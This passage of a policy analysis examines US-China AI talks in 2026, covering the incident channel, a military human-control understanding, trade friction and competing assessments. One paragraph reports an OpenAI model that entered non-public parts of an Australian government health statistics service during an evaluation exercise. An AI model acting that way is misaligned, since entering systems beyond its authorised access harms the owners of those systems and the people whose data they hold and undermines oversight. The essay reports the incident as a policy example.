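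Beijing may have agreed to the military rule but preferred not to publish it, or Bessent may have turned Xi's general remark about human control into something more specific. Written confirmation from China would settle the question and give Washington something to cite if it later accused China of breaking the rule, although a clear text could follow only one of Bessent's two versions.

It is also unclear whether the exchange planned for November took place. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the governments had announced no separate date for it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). No report of a separate session seemed to have appeared by early December. The governments could count the leaders' conversation as the exchange, but neither Bessent's account nor Xinhua's mentions the comparison of testing methods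 that Bessent had said he expected. Xinhua reports only that the leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship.

### What the incident channel still lacks

The governments have not said publicly what counts as an incident, and one case shows why this is hard to define. EconoTimes reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

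Washington could argue that such a case does not concern Beijing, because the victim was Australian and the damage seems to have been slight. Beijing could reply that a model able to get into an Australian government system might get into a Chinese one next. The threshold the Americans proposed in New York, a threat to national security, would not settle the argument, because the sending country would have to decide whether the other country's security was at risk and might know little about the systems the model could reach.

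The two governments also have not said who would staff the channel. Bessent leads the American side of the talks, but the American institute that tests frontier models belongs to the commerce department, which also runs the chip controls. Chinese officials might hesitate to send that department details of an accident in a Chinese laboratory. The two armed forces also agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication, so if a military AI system caused an incident, officials might not know whether to use the AI channel or a military one.

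The receiver's duties are just as vague. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries lack a common understanding of how to respond to a warning, so one of them could still mistake a technical failure for an attack. A minimal rule might require the receiver only to confirm that the message had arrived. A stronger one might require it to delay retaliation for a few hours while the sender investigated. The stronger rule would be more useful in a crisis but require more trust, because a government that had ordered an attack could send a warning to gain time.

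Neither government has explained how it would check that the other was using the channel properly. A government can test some of the warnings it receives by examining its own computers, but it is much harder to tell when the other side has withheld one. If a Chinese agent broke into an American hospital and Beijing stayed silent, Washington would have to trace the agent and then show that Chinese officials had known about it. The Shenzhen understanding has a similar weakness. A military could produce a record showing that an officer approved a strike, but outsiders would struggle to tell whether the officer had made the decision or only signed the record afterwards.

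### Talks and hostile acts in the same weeks

Each step on AI came close to a hostile act by at least one of the governments.

| Step on AI | Friction at about the same time |
|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | On the same day, Washington announces higher tariffs on Chinese electric cars and semiconductors |
| Lima understanding, November 2024 | In early December, Washington restricts more chip exports and Beijing bans exports of gallium and germanium to the United States |
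| Beijing summit, May 2026 | In April, the White House accuses China of copying American AI models on an industrial scale |
| New York talks and Washington summit, September 2026 | Earlier that month, American agencies name six Chinese AI companies in their advisory on distillation, and Beijing threatens countermeasures |
| Shenzhen meeting, November 2026 | That week, Washington tightens controls on chips in foreign data centres, and Beijing threatens countermeasures |

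On 16 November, in the week of the Shenzhen meeting, a reporter asked Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, whether a declaration on AI supply chains signed by the United States and nine other countries would affect the leaders' meeting. Mao criticised "closed and exclusive" circles in AI. According to China News Service, she then said only that the two sides remained in touch about the meeting.

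Beijing could easily have made better American behaviour a condition of talks, but it did not. In July 2024, by contrast, it had suspended arms control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan. Beijing therefore seems able to choose when distrust should stop talks. It may have reacted differently because Taiwan matters more to it than AI supply chains, or because it had more to gain from the Shenzhen meeting, which China was hosting.

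American officials also kept cooperation and rivalry separate. In the same interview where he described the military understanding, Bessent said that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He argued that competition had nothing to do with an agreement to keep humans in charge of major operations. This separation is reasonable for a rule that leaves each side's relative strength unchanged, but it would be harder to defend for a limit on training frontier models, which would directly affect who was ahead.

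### How far the talks count against the claim

The United States and China agreed to talk about AI and to set up a channel even though they lacked strategic mutual trust and were trading accusations of theft and containment. This rules out the strongest version of the claim, that governments must trust each other before they can agree to any cooperation on AI.

A defender of the claim could answer that relations between the leaders had improved. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and in September they agreed to describe the relationship as "strategic stability". In 2025, when tariffs between the two countries briefly exceeded 100 per cent, the United States and China held no official AI talks. This pattern fits the view that political conditions must be right before technical work can begin.

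It does not show that those conditions include trust. Trump's government had shown little interest in the dialogue when it took office, and Mythos gave it a reason to reconsider. Friendlier leaders can also agree to a meeting because each wants a successful summit, even if neither has become more confident that the other will pass up a chance to take advantage. An alarming AI incident during a period of bad relations would have given clearer evidence of whether fear alone could start talks.

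The governments also risked too little in these agreements to test the claim for deeper cooperation. In the one-round game, suppose that agreeing in principle to a channel risks a loss (k) of only 0.02, perhaps some embarrassment if the other side never appoints anyone to answer it. With t at 0.5, as in the earlier example of exchanging warnings, the formula gives a minimum trust of about 4 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for exchanging the warnings. Two governments with 20 per cent confidence in each other would therefore announce a channel but not use it for anything sensitive.

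So far the public record fits that outcome as well as it fits a channel that will work. Neither government has disclosed sending any warning, though a working channel might well be secret. The Lima and Shenzhen understandings also require little of either government, because each calls for restraint that both probably wanted to show anyway.

### Optimists and sceptics

Kelly and colleagues make the optimistic case that the United States and China need to talk regularly before the first AI crisis. Officials who already know whom to call should lose less time when something goes wrong, even if they have not agreed on every definition. Xiao takes a similar but more modest position. In May 2026, according to AI Safety in China, Xiao called a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and recommended narrow work on clearly shared risks. The September agreement is similarly narrow. Kyle Chan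 of Brookings is also cautiously hopeful about limited exchanges, but warns that distrust could slow even these.

The sceptics doubt that the announcements have much substance. Triolo expected the September talks to solve no major problem, and *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), a news report on the Washington summit, described the summit as "marked more by pomp than substance". LaRoche's objection is more serious, because it applies even if both governments are sincere. Two honest officials who interpret a warning differently can still start a crisis, and regular meetings will not prevent this unless the officials use them to agree on procedures.

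On present evidence, the sceptics describe the agreement more accurately, while the optimists are predicting what officials will do with it. That prediction can next be judged in mid-December, when Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami. AI will compete for their attention with tariff cuts and a trade truce that they have not yet settled. A fifth friendly statement on AI would add little. If the governments named the offices at each end of the channel and had them exchange a practice message, they would at least show that someone will answer.
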